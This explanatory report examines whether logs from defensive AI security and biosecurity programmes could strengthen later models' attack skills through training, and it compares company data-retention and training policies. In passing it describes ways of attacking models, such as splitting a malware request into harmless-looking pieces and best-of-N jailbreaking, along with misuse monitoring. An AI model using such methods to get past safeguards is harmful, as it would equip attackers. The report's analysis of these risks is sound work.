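# Whether defensive AI deployments strengthen dangerous capabilities through training data

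## How defensive use could turn into attack skill

A defensive deployment gives people access to an AI model for a protective purpose, such as finding and fixing software flaws, screening orders for biological material, or testing how people could misuse a model. Much of this work happens in trusted access programmes, in which an AI company vets users and gives them a model with fewer restrictions in a sensitive field. Examples in software security include Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which started with partners such as Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and OpenAI's Daybreak.

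Defensive work leaves records of what defenders did with the current model, and a company could train its next model on them. That would probably make the next model better at finding and fixing flaws, as intended. But defensive and offensive security work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques" (OpenAI, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, 2025), so the same training could also make the model better at breaking into systems. The feedback loop is this path from defensive use, through training data, to a later model that is better at attack.

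### Three kinds of defensive deployment

In software security, an engineer at a bank might ask a model to find flaws in the bank's payment code. The model reads files, runs the program, follows some false leads and finds an input that gets past a check. It proposes a fix, the engineer rejects part of it, and the second version passes the tests. Finding the flaw is called vulnerability discovery, and turning it into a working attack is a further step called exploit development. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploit development was what most worried Anthropic's testers about the model behind Glasswing.

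Usage data is everything a deployment produces, including prompts, outputs, tool calls, results, corrections and ratings. A trajectory is the full step-by-step record of one task, including failed attempts. The bank's trajectory would contain the flaw, the false leads, the rejected fix and the accepted one. OpenAI says Daybreak's users validate flaws, rank risks, generate and test fixes, and produce evidence. Most of those steps end in a result that someone could later score.

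*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 session logs of this kind, which the firm Alias Robotics collected over fourteen months through its open-source security agent. The logs include failed commands, interpretations of tool output, checks on patches, and human corrections of the model's work. A rough automatic classification labelled 36.4% of the prompts as offensive and 4.4% as defensive. Anyone could use the tool, so these proportions can't be assumed to hold for a vetted programme. But professional testers attack systems in order to secure them, so even defensive work can produce data that looks offensive.

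The everyday defensive use of AI in biosecurity is screening orders for custom DNA. Before a company makes a sequence, a model compares it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and passes any suspicious match to a human reviewer. The usage data would be the sequence, the matches, the model's verdict and the reviewer's decision, which is closer to a set of graded answers than to a record of lab work. But trusted access in biology also extends to research. Anthropic gives vetted life scientists, as well as security teams, access to Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cybersecurity and biology, and a scientist's session can contain much more than screening results.

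People who test a model for misuse act as attackers would. A contractor might ask a chatbot for working malware, first directly and then in pieces that look harmless on their own. Anthropic uses workers from outside platforms for adversarial testing, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also covers an external bug bounty on the models' cyber safeguards. A log of such a test would contain each attempt, whether the safeguards worked, and each reply, including the harmful answer where they failed.

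### Where the records can enter a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them. Training adjusts the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model that must complete "Instead of turning left, she turned". Its first guesses are close to random, but after training on millions of sentences it produces plausible words. The model does not store these sentences as files, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, and Anthropic removes duplicates before training partly to make that rarer. Because what the model learned is in its weights, deleting a log after training does not remove what the model learned from it.

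In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. For GPT-6 Astra, that collection contained more than ten trillion tokens (word fragments), according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Public write-ups of attack techniques can enter the collection, as IBM has warned security researchers. A few thousand defenders' sessions would be a tiny fraction of it. Any effect they have is more likely to come from the later stages, where developers use less data and choose it more carefully.

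Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer could select trajectories in which a model found and repaired a flaw, and train the next model to produce similar steps. Stretches of a trajectory that are labeled negative can also be useful for training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team fine-tuned a model on coding sessions. When they ignored every stretch with a negative label, the average score on three code-repair benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%.

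In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to a score. Defensive work can supply the tasks. The Qwen Team builds them from pull requests, the proposals through which programmers submit changes to shared code:

- Its pipeline separates the fix from the test that came with it.
- It winds the project back to the state before the fix and packages it in a self-contained environment.
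- It adds a pass/fail script, which must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

The model can then practise the task repeatedly, earning a reward for each pass. The tasks came from ordinary pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a security fix that includes a test has the same parts.

Usage data can also supply the score. A user who accepts a patch, asks for another try or gives up has in effect graded the model. The Qwen Team turned such reactions into labels on separate stretches of a session, then trained the model towards the good stretches and away from the bad ones. In the older form of reward signal, a person rates several answers against each other, and training favours the kind they preferred. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning among the model's training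 text.

Developers can repeat all this in a data flywheel, a cycle in which use produces data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more use. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on an agent that operates computer screens, describes the training half of such a cycle. The latest model generated trajectories, a check accepted or rejected each one, and the developers sent each to the training stage it suited. The main source of new data was the model under training rather than its customers.

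Data from defensive use can instead train a safety classifier, a separate model that detects requests or outputs that may be harmful. Anthropic explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers around it. When these detect a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model answers instead. Training a classifier on a tester's malware requests changes the classifier's weights but not the main model's, so the main model learns nothing about malware from it. The classifier does learn what an attack looks like, but it is designed to classify text rather than write exploits.

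The same record can help train both safety models and general models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use flagged conversations to train models for its Trust and Safety team. Its current notice lists flagged conversations among the sources of training data in general, and says Anthropic may use the same material at more than one stage and again for newer models. Saying that Anthropic uses this data for safety therefore doesn't establish which models it trained on the data.

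### The chain, and a rough product

For defensive use to end in better-equipped attackers, five things have to happen:

1. The company keeps the usage data.
2. It admits the data to the training of a general model.
3. The data adds something that substitutes would not have added.
4. Part of that gain carries over from defence to attack.
5. The stronger model reaches people who misuse it.

A company can keep data without training on it. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Mythos models and says the purpose is safety monitoring. For its commercial products, it rules out training on customers' chats and coding sessions unless the customer opts in or sends feedback. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic relies on safeguards alone to stop the public from misusing whatever attack skill the weights contain.

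The first four links fit into a rough formula:

**extra attack skill = share of data admitted × counterfactual gain × fraction that transfers**

The share of data admitted covers both keeping and admitting, since a company cannot train on records it no longer has.

The counterfactual gain is the improvement a dataset brings beyond what the developer would have achieved without it. A developer who lacked defenders' logs would put the effort into something else. For GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI generated synthetic data in areas where specialised data was scarce, and worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real tasks. If substitutes like these would bring a model to 68 points on a test and the logs bring it to 72, the counterfactual gain is 4 points, regardless of the model's total improvement. Published results seldom isolate this gain. The Qwen Team's method of learning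 from user reactions raised the score on a private benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%, but the lower score came from plain fine-tuning, not from a model trained without usage data. The 13.3-point difference therefore measures the benefit of a better way of using feedback, and is little guide to how much the sessions themselves contributed.

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. It is fairly common in general. For example, general-purpose reinforcement learning transferred substantially to the UI-TARS-2 agent's own tasks. In the formula, the fraction that transfers is the number of points gained on an attack test for each point gained on a defensive one.

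In an invented example, a company trains its next model on all its defensive usage data. The data produces a counterfactual gain of 4 points on a defensive test, and half of that gain carries over to an attack test, so the model scores 2 points higher there than it would have without the data. Over the same period, general progress (larger training runs, better methods, more code) adds 20 points. The attack score rises from 40 to 62, and defenders' data accounts for one eleventh of the rise. The table varies the example, again with invented numbers.

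| Case | Share admitted | Counterfactual gain | Fraction that transfers | Extra points on the attack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A quarter of users opt in | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The company trains on none of the data | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Synthetic data would have done as well | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The skill is purely defensive | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The loop is a concern only if all three factors are well above zero. If any one of them is zero, the loop breaks, so a skeptic needs to win only one of the three arguments.

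The formula is crude in two ways. It treats the gain as proportional to the amount of data, but a well-chosen quarter of the records could bring most of the benefit. It also assumes that the benefit shows up first on a defensive test. Training on a log in which a tester builds a working exploit might raise the attack score without changing the defensive score, and the formula would then wrongly give an attack gain of zero. For such records, the gain has to mean improvement on the task in the record, which is already an attack task, so the fraction that transfers is close to one.

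### Why "it got better afterwards" is weak evidence

Attack scores were already rising before defensive programmes began, and they have risen since. OpenAI reported scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI's trusted access programme for defenders did not yet exist, though its flaw-finding tool, Aardvark, was already in private beta, so there was a little defensive use. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tracked these abilities since 2023, found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

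General progress is the obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic explains Mythos Preview's skill this way, saying that a model that understands and modifies complex software well can also find its flaws. Later releases fit this explanation. The score on a cybersecurity benchmark rose from 61.7% to 76.3% between Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and vetted defenders had been using the earlier model. But a simulated robotics score also rose, from 27.6% to 64.9%, between the corresponding Fable models, and bug reports would not explain that gain.

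Developers also deliberately train models for attack skill. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company trained to find unknown flaws and build exploit chains for approved defenders. The company also trained it to refuse less, which makes comparisons even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while the general model it was built on completed 1.5%. Most of that gap reflects greater willingness to comply. The general model did better on one hard exploit-building test under the standard limit on steps.

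None of this shows that the programmes' data had no effect, and timing doesn't rule it out either. OpenAI was still acquiring data for GPT-6 Astra until 6 August 2026 and put the model on the European market on 3 September, so a record can reach a released model within weeks. To measure the effect of a programme's data, a developer would have to train one model with it and another with the best available substitutes, keep everything else the same, and run both on the same attack tests with refusals switched off. With the invented numbers above, the model trained on the programme's data would score 62 and the other 60. Outsiders see only the released model, so they would know only that the score had gone up by 22.

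## Four positions on the feedback loop

Without a comparison like that, opinions about the feedback loop rest on indirect arguments, and few people seem to have argued about the loop. Most of the companies and researchers below were writing about something else, such as a dataset, a model launch or customers' privacy, so the positions attributed to them here are partly inferred.

### Records of real security work are scarce

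The case for taking the loop seriously starts with Mayoral-Vilches's argument that language models are held back in security work by a lack of records of experts on the job, "not base-model capability". Mayoral-Vilches credits the finding to PentestGPT, an earlier project on penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Alias Robotics acted on the idea by designing its security agent mainly to collect data and secondarily to serve users. Researchers get the agent free, and it logs their sessions unless they opt out.

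On this account, other kinds of training data don't capture what a professional does over dozens of steps, such as dropping a bad lead, recovering from a failed command or working out whether a target is within the agreed scope. A model learns what security writing looks like from security articles and which answers people want from curated question sets. Reinforcement learning rewards a narrow result, such as success in a capture-the-flag challenge. Mayoral-Vilches grants that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning without human examples, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1-Zero model. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek went back to fine-tuning on examples as part of the fix.

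If this is right, a trusted access programme collects the material that later models need. Mayoral-Vilches suggests that Alias Robotics' logs accumulate fast enough to justify retraining a security model every week. The large AI companies collect similar records because security workers use their models, and the paper warns of a breach or "politically motivated repurposing" of those records.

Some analysts make the same assumption about attackers' data. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that experts fear sessions on Chinese cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) could become training data on which routes into critical infrastructure work best. A defender's penetration test would leave a similar record.

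Bug hunters share the premise too, but they worry about their livelihoods. HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outside researchers for reports of flaws. Its launch announcement for AI penetration-testing agents, reposted by CIO Influence, described them as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence". Researchers asked whether that meant their own reports. Joel Margolis, a bounty hunter since 2017, wrote about an advertisement in which HackerOne boasted of training on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data". The co-founders walked back that claim after complaints. *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, from the newsletter tl;dr sec, summarises Margolis's post and argues that it would be "illogical" for bounty platforms not to build agents with their data, because a rival with better agents might put them out of business.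 Nobody in this dispute was talking about helping attackers, but if bounty reports are good enough to train a replacement for a bug hunter, they could probably train an attacker's tool as well.

### Attack skill follows general ability

By contrast, Anthropic's red team, which tests models by attacking with them, called Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" in an April 2026 post quoted by Rathod (2026). Anthropic's Glasswing announcement likewise attributes them to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. That presumably refers to deliberate training, not to any security write-ups in the pretraining data.

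A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, which much other software uses to encode and decode video, shows why the explanation is plausible. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it. Running the line again would probably not have helped. Finding the flaw required understanding what the code was doing, and a model could learn to do that from ordinary programming.

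Mythos Preview also had this skill before Glasswing produced any records. But Anthropic was explaining one model's abilities and made no claim here about the value of defenders' data. One can infer that if general training also produces attack skill, a developer who discarded every defender's log would still end up with a model almost as skilled at attack.

Rathod notes that the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. The general-ability view is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. On this view, skill still carries over from defence to attack, but defenders' records supply little of it.

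### Developers choose what enters training

A model learns from a log only if someone trains it on that log. Companies that promise not to train on customers' data are in effect offering to break the loop at the training step, no matter how valuable the data is or how easily skills transfer.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company trains on enterprise customers' data only if they opt in. Eligible customers can also have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or outputs after answering. Anthropic has a similar rule against training on commercial customers' sessions.

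HackerOne extends the promise to the researchers who send in reports. *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) says the company does not "train, fine-tune, or otherwise improve" language models on confidential data from customers or researchers. It holds Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, which run the models for it, to the same terms. HackerOne's documentation calls the principle "Inference, not training", meaning that its agents can read a customer's records during a job, but nobody uses those records to adjust the model's weights. SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns* reports that HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, repeated the promise during the dispute with bug hunters, and that the rival platforms Intigriti and Bugcrowd affirmed similar policies.

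Providers have a reason to keep records even if they never train on them. Someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests may become visible only when the provider looks at the requests together. OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing that would do this without giving its staff the content:

- The records stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form, with keys that only the customer controls.
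- Automated checks look for suspicious patterns across related sessions.
- OpenAI receives an alert with the type of activity and its severity, and the customer decides whether to share anything more.

If the system works as OpenAI describes it, a company could watch for misuse without holding records that its staff could read or train on.

All these companies present their promises as protection for confidential information. None presents them as a way to keep attack skill out of future models, so the companies only imply the argument that separation can break the loop.

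### Defenders gain more from early access

One can accept that defensive deployments feed some skill back into models through training data and still favour giving defenders strong models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes the present as a "defender's window", meaning "a limited opportunity to put advanced AI into defenders' hands" before strong attack capabilities spread. Glasswing rests on the same reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes giving defenders "a head start", and a company official called the project "a shot in the arm to defense" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

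Published estimates suggest the window will be short. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told Axios in April that other companies would release comparable models in six to eighteen months. By June, Anthropic expected many of them to do so within six to twelve months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). IAPS estimated that Chinese models could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner.

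A lead of a few months could still do lasting good, because the software in use has many old flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have fixed everywhere. By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman describes asking a publicly available model to check a simple personal website. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. Brockman also expects more durable gains, since OpenAI has started training models to write very secure code, and models that are good at mathematics could help prove that software is secure. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

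Outside the companies, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before release. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where staff can monitor and block them. Attackers can instead download an open-weight model a few months behind the best, strip out its safety training and fine-tune it for attack. If Saxe is right, most attackers would get little direct benefit from a closed model that defenders' data had improved.

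Saxe concludes that AI companies should let defenders use the best tools and "give them an unfair advantage". Saxe wants those tools widely available, with monitoring, whereas Glasswing, which also gave defenders a head start, began with a small group of chosen partners.

The invented numbers from the previous section illustrate how the argument applies to the loop. General progress added 20 points to the attack score from one model to the next, and defenders' data added 2. If the models were five months apart, 2 points would equal about two weeks of general progress, so the loop would bring each level of attack skill forward by that much. Defenders might well accept that in return for a six-month lead, though the effect could grow if the loop repeated with every new model.

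### The nearest thing to a direct argument

Greg Dahlman (2026) came close to discussing the loop in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a mailing list for open-source security. He considered whether a developer who shows a chatbot an unpublished flaw might leak it to other users through training. Dahlman complained that most providers opt non-enterprise users into training by default, but pointed out that the list allows at most 14 days of secrecy, far less time than it takes to train a large model. The flaw would therefore be public before a model trained on it was ready.

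This works for individual flaws, but it hardly applies to the general skill of finding them, which doesn't go out of date when a flaw becomes public. It also depends on training being slow. A developer who followed Mayoral-Vilches's suggestion and retrained a specialised model every week could fit two rounds into the 14 days.

The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer argues that models find bugs because they "train on the public corpus of code and its patches". They have learned what repaired code looks like, so flaws stand out as departures from it. If Ottenheimer is right, defensive work does make models better at attacking, but much of the effect may come from training on published fixes, which promises about private logs would not prevent.

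Mayoral-Vilches discusses the danger briefly, in a passage on dual use, arguing that security workers were already producing these records, so collecting them centrally "does not change the underlying capability surface". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main argument, that models are weak because they lack expert records. If that is right, training on the collected logs should change what a model can do. The two claims are consistent only if "capability surface" means what human attackers can already do.

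### Which views can be true together

Anthropic could be right about where Mythos Preview's skill came from, and OpenAI and HackerOne could also keep their promises about data. Separation would then keep the excluded records out of training, but it would hardly slow the growth of attack skill, because those records would have added little.

The scarcity argument and the general-ability argument disagree about what produces the capability. Expert records can't be the main bottleneck for a model that reached the same level through general training, but they could be for another model. Mayoral-Vilches proposes fine-tuning models of seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and a small model may need expert examples to learn what a large one learns from general training.

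The word "general" also hides some of the disagreement. When a model repairs a bank's payment code, the session is both security data and ordinary coding data. A developer could train the model on thousands of such sessions and truthfully say it had improved at coding.

Those who believe the records are valuable have the most reason to want them kept separate. Mayoral-Vilches argues that the only way to keep such work confidential without losing the benefits of AI is to run a security model on the operator's own premises. But the plan to protect future sessions this way depends on training the private models on logs of past sessions pooled from many other operators.

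The head-start argument is compatible with all of this. HackerOne promises not to train on its users' data, and in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague also argues that its testing agents find the flaws that attackers with models like Mythos would find, only "sooner". If separation works, private logs create no trade-off, because defenders can have early access without feeding the loop. The head-start argument supports giving defenders a strong model, but a company that also wants to train on what they do with it needs a further reason.

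### Where the positions part

Five questions separate these views:

1. Is the data admitted to training? A promise to enterprise customers doesn't settle this for everyone else. Dahlman's complaint was about non-enterprise accounts, which some volunteers who maintain open-source software presumably use.
2. What does the data add? This is where the scarcity and general-ability arguments conflict most directly. The answer may differ between small specialised models and the largest general ones, and between routine sessions and rare expert work.
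3. Does the gain transfer to attack? The general-ability argument suggests that it does, but "attack" covers several skills. In one set of tests that Cheng and colleagues describe, every model could trigger known flaws, while few could get far in turning them into working exploits. Practice at finding and fixing flaws might help much less with that later step.
4. Can a company keep the data separate, and can anyone check? A customer can read the promise but can't inspect the training data. Ottenheimer's argument also implies that sealing off private logs would leave published patches as a route into training.
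5. What would separation cost defenders? If their records are as valuable as Mayoral-Vilches thinks, leaving them out makes the next model worse at defence as well. In the invented example, it would avoid 2 points of attack skill and give up 4 points of defensive skill. If general ability explains nearly everything, separation costs defenders almost nothing, but it also does little to hold back attackers.

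## Whether defenders' data is used for training

Under published policies, most professional defenders' data is not used for training. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise not to train on a business customer's sessions unless the customer agrees. But some defenders use consumer accounts, which have looser rules, and even a business user can release a whole session for training by clicking thumbs-down.

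### Three promises that are easy to confuse

An AI company can promise not to store a defender's session, not to let its staff read it, or not to train on it. These promises are separate. A company could delete every session after 30 days but train on it before then, or store sessions for years and never train on them. Of the three, only the promise to store nothing, if kept, makes later training impossible.

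In August 2026, OpenAI made all three promises to eligible customers who have zero data retention and use its models through the API, which lets a customer's own software call a model. The first two promises have one exception. If an image may show child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, because the law requires the company to report such material.

The table shows how the promises vary between accounts as of December 2026.

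| Account | Does the company keep sessions? | Can its staff read them? | Can it train on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic consumer plans | Yes, for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows training | Flagged chats can go to safety review | Yes, unless the user opts out, and sometimes even then |
| Anthropic business accounts, Mythos and Fable models | Yes, for 30 days by default | Only approved reviewers, mainly when a session is flagged | Only with permission |
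| OpenAI API accounts with zero data retention | No | No | Only with permission |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Yes, unless the customer has arranged zero data retention separately | Not stated in the programme's help page | Not stated there either; the enterprise rule presumably covers companies |

### Which defenders get which terms

Under its contract with business customers, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." This wording comes from a copy archived by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms for changes. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates the contract to June 2025 and lists no changes to it as of late October 2026.

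When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the records that Anthropic requires for its strongest models stay in the cloud provider's environment, and Anthropic processes them on the customer's behalf. Defenders using these platforms have to read Amazon's or Google's data terms as well as Anthropic's.

Glasswing partners are business customers, so the ban on training presumably covers them. They may also have agreed to additional terms, since Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers to accept any that Anthropic presents before they join a trusted access programme. Anthropic's public page on Glasswing includes no such terms, only a promise to "share what we learn" with the industry. Any additional terms could tighten or loosen the ban on training without outsiders knowing.

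A spokesperson quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) said that partners had asked for confidentiality protections, which were included in their agreements. Anthropic later adapted these protections so that partners could share important findings outside the programme. These terms determine who may discuss a flaw, but not whether Anthropic may train on the session that found it.

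Daybreak is open to a wider group. Companies can presumably rely on OpenAI's August promise to enterprise customers not to train on their data without consent. But individuals can also apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two tiers, in which some models refuse fewer requests for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. If Dahlman is right that most providers opt non-enterprise users into training by default, an independent researcher on Daybreak Blue may need to check whether their account is opted in.

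The volunteers who maintain open-source software may have the weakest protection against their data being used for training. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reported that qualifying maintainers could get six months of Anthropic's Max 20x plan free, to help them deal with the surge in reported flaws. Max is a consumer plan, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allows the company to train on a consumer's chats and coding sessions unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* required existing users to choose a setting by October 2025 to keep using Claude, so a maintainer should at least have seen the choice. But unless the free offer came with its own terms, maintainers have to opt out to keep their data out of training, while the security team at a bank that depends on their library is protected by a contractual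 ban.

### Why Anthropic began keeping sessions

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs from these models, and from later models of similar ability, on every platform (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). Forrester warned its clients that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated and that they could not opt out.

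Anthropic wanted the records so it could look for misuse spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through.

But stored sessions could also be used for training, and 30 days is long enough to copy them into a training set. The surest protection against the feedback loop is to keep no records at all. Monitoring for misuse rules that out, so the customer has to rely on the company's promise about how it will use the records.

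At the launch, Anthropic promised, "We won't use this data to train new Claude models", or for any purpose unrelated to safety, as quoted by a commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. The commenter was more worried that Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days in "almost all cases", but the words "new Claude models" matter more for the feedback loop. A safety classifier serves a safety purpose and arguably isn't a new Claude model, so the wording left Anthropic room to train one on the data. Anthropic makes a broader promise in *API and data retention*, that it never uses retained data "for model training without your express permission". Read literally, that promise also covers classifiers.

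By default, the company also bars its staff from reading the stored sessions. If an automated system flags a session, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each time they do is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

Many customers objected anyway. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that some banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them at all. On 19 August OpenAI said it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models, and previewed Private Safety Processing as a way to do so. It noted that other companies' retention requirements conflicted with many customers' obligations. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that Anthropic was working on a similar system with more than 100 customers,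 according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September. It lets customers store the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and sends alerts to their staff, so that nobody at Anthropic has to read a session. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also denies that the June rule was meant to obtain training data, and says the company has "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

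Anthropic still retains data from Mythos and Fable 5.1 for 30 days by default. While the new system was being introduced, it offered eligible customers zero data retention as a stopgap, which it can withdraw. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only the Fable models under that offer, not the Mythos models that vetted defenders use. Willing's headline, which said Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement for both Mythos and Fable 5.1, overstates the change.

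Eligible organisations can now use Mythos models under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. FIS, a financial technology company that tests its systems through Glasswing, said the safeguards would extend that work while keeping the retained data in its own account. Each part of the safeguards is optional, so a Glasswing partner that changes nothing stays on the 30-day rule.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but never defended 30 days in particular. The September change further weakens the case for central storage. If automated checks on customers' own storage catch as much misuse, a company can monitor defenders without holding a copy of their work. OpenAI already combines monitoring with zero data retention for GPT-6 Cyber, a security model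 with its own approval process. Projects with zero data retention can use the model only after setting up Private Safety Processing.

### What the exceptions let through

Anthropic describes its exceptions in more detail than OpenAI does in its August announcement or on its Daybreak page, so Anthropic's are easier to trace. They differ a good deal in whether a defender's session could be used to train a general model.

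Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a programme through which businesses can choose to share their sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Once an administrator joins, Anthropic receives the inputs and outputs of every member's sessions that run through its own API. It may train on them and can store them for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves sooner. Accounts with zero data retention can't join.

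The contract is broader than this description. It lets Anthropic use "the data that Customer submits to the Services" and doesn't mention Claude Code. Neither version excludes security work, so a participating company whose engineers use Claude Code to look for flaws would hand over full trajectories. These sessions can be used to train the main model. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, a notice for business customers, gives sessions from this programme as an example of its training data.

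When a user gives feedback by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train its models on it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* confirms that this applies to business accounts. If the engineer at the bank in the earlier example gave the rejected patch a thumbs down, Anthropic would have the flaw, the failed fix and a human grade, which is close to the labelled sessions the Qwen Team used for fine-tuning.

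Anthropic removes the user's and customer's identifiers before using the data, and it leaves out raw material from connected services unless someone has copied it into the conversation. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can also switch the buttons off. A careful security team would do that, but a small one might not know it needs to.

Automated misuse detectors are more likely to flag security work than most other work, because a defender's request for a test exploit looks much like an attacker's. Anthropic can keep a business customer's flagged session for up to two years, even under zero data retention, but its promise not to train on the data without permission still applies during that time.

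Consumers have less protection. Even after they opt out of training, Anthropic trains models on their flagged material to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research". Anthropic's consumer notice, *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, lists training models for its Safeguards team as one such use. It doesn't rule out others, and safety research could well involve the main model. A ConductAtlas comparison shows that Anthropic kept this exception almost word for word when it revised its privacy policy in July 2026. The stated purposes suggest that most of this data trains safety tools, but the terms would allow Anthropic to train a general model on some of it.

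Training a separate safety classifier is the least worrying use of a session as far as the feedback loop is concerned, as long as the same records don't also go into another training set. A defender might still object over confidentiality.

**Legal holds.** A law or court order can require a company to keep a record past its deletion date. That doesn't allow the company to train on the record, but the company may still have it if the rules on training later change.

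### HackerOne and TryHackMe

Companies that sell security testing make similar promises, and two of them had to defend theirs in 2026. HackerOne's dispute with bug hunters began on 26 January, when the company announced that it had trained its testing agents with "proprietary exploit intelligence" from years of testing real companies' systems (HackerOne, 2026). SC Media reported that in February Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, denied that the company trained generative AI models, either itself or through other companies, on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data.

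Both statements can be true if HackerOne was using "trained" loosely. A developer can improve an agent without changing any model's weights, by rewriting its instructions, giving it better tools or letting it look up old cases. HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust* explains how the company's AI assistant, Hai, looks up old cases. If a customer asks how their team handled a similar flaw before, Hai fetches the past reports that the customer is allowed to see and gives them to a language model, which retains nothing afterwards.

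The denials don't all cover the same data. Sprague ruled out training on researchers' submissions in general. Singh and Prins rule it out for "confidential" customer or researcher data, which seems to leave out reports that are already public. The promise in Hai's documentation lacks that qualifier but covers only generative AI. HackerOne has long used older machine-learning models to analyse data for tasks such as classifying flaws, but these matter little here because a model that sorts reports into categories can't write an exploit. The company also says it would train language models on confidential customer data only with the customer's permission, but it doesn't mention there asking the researcher who wrote the report.

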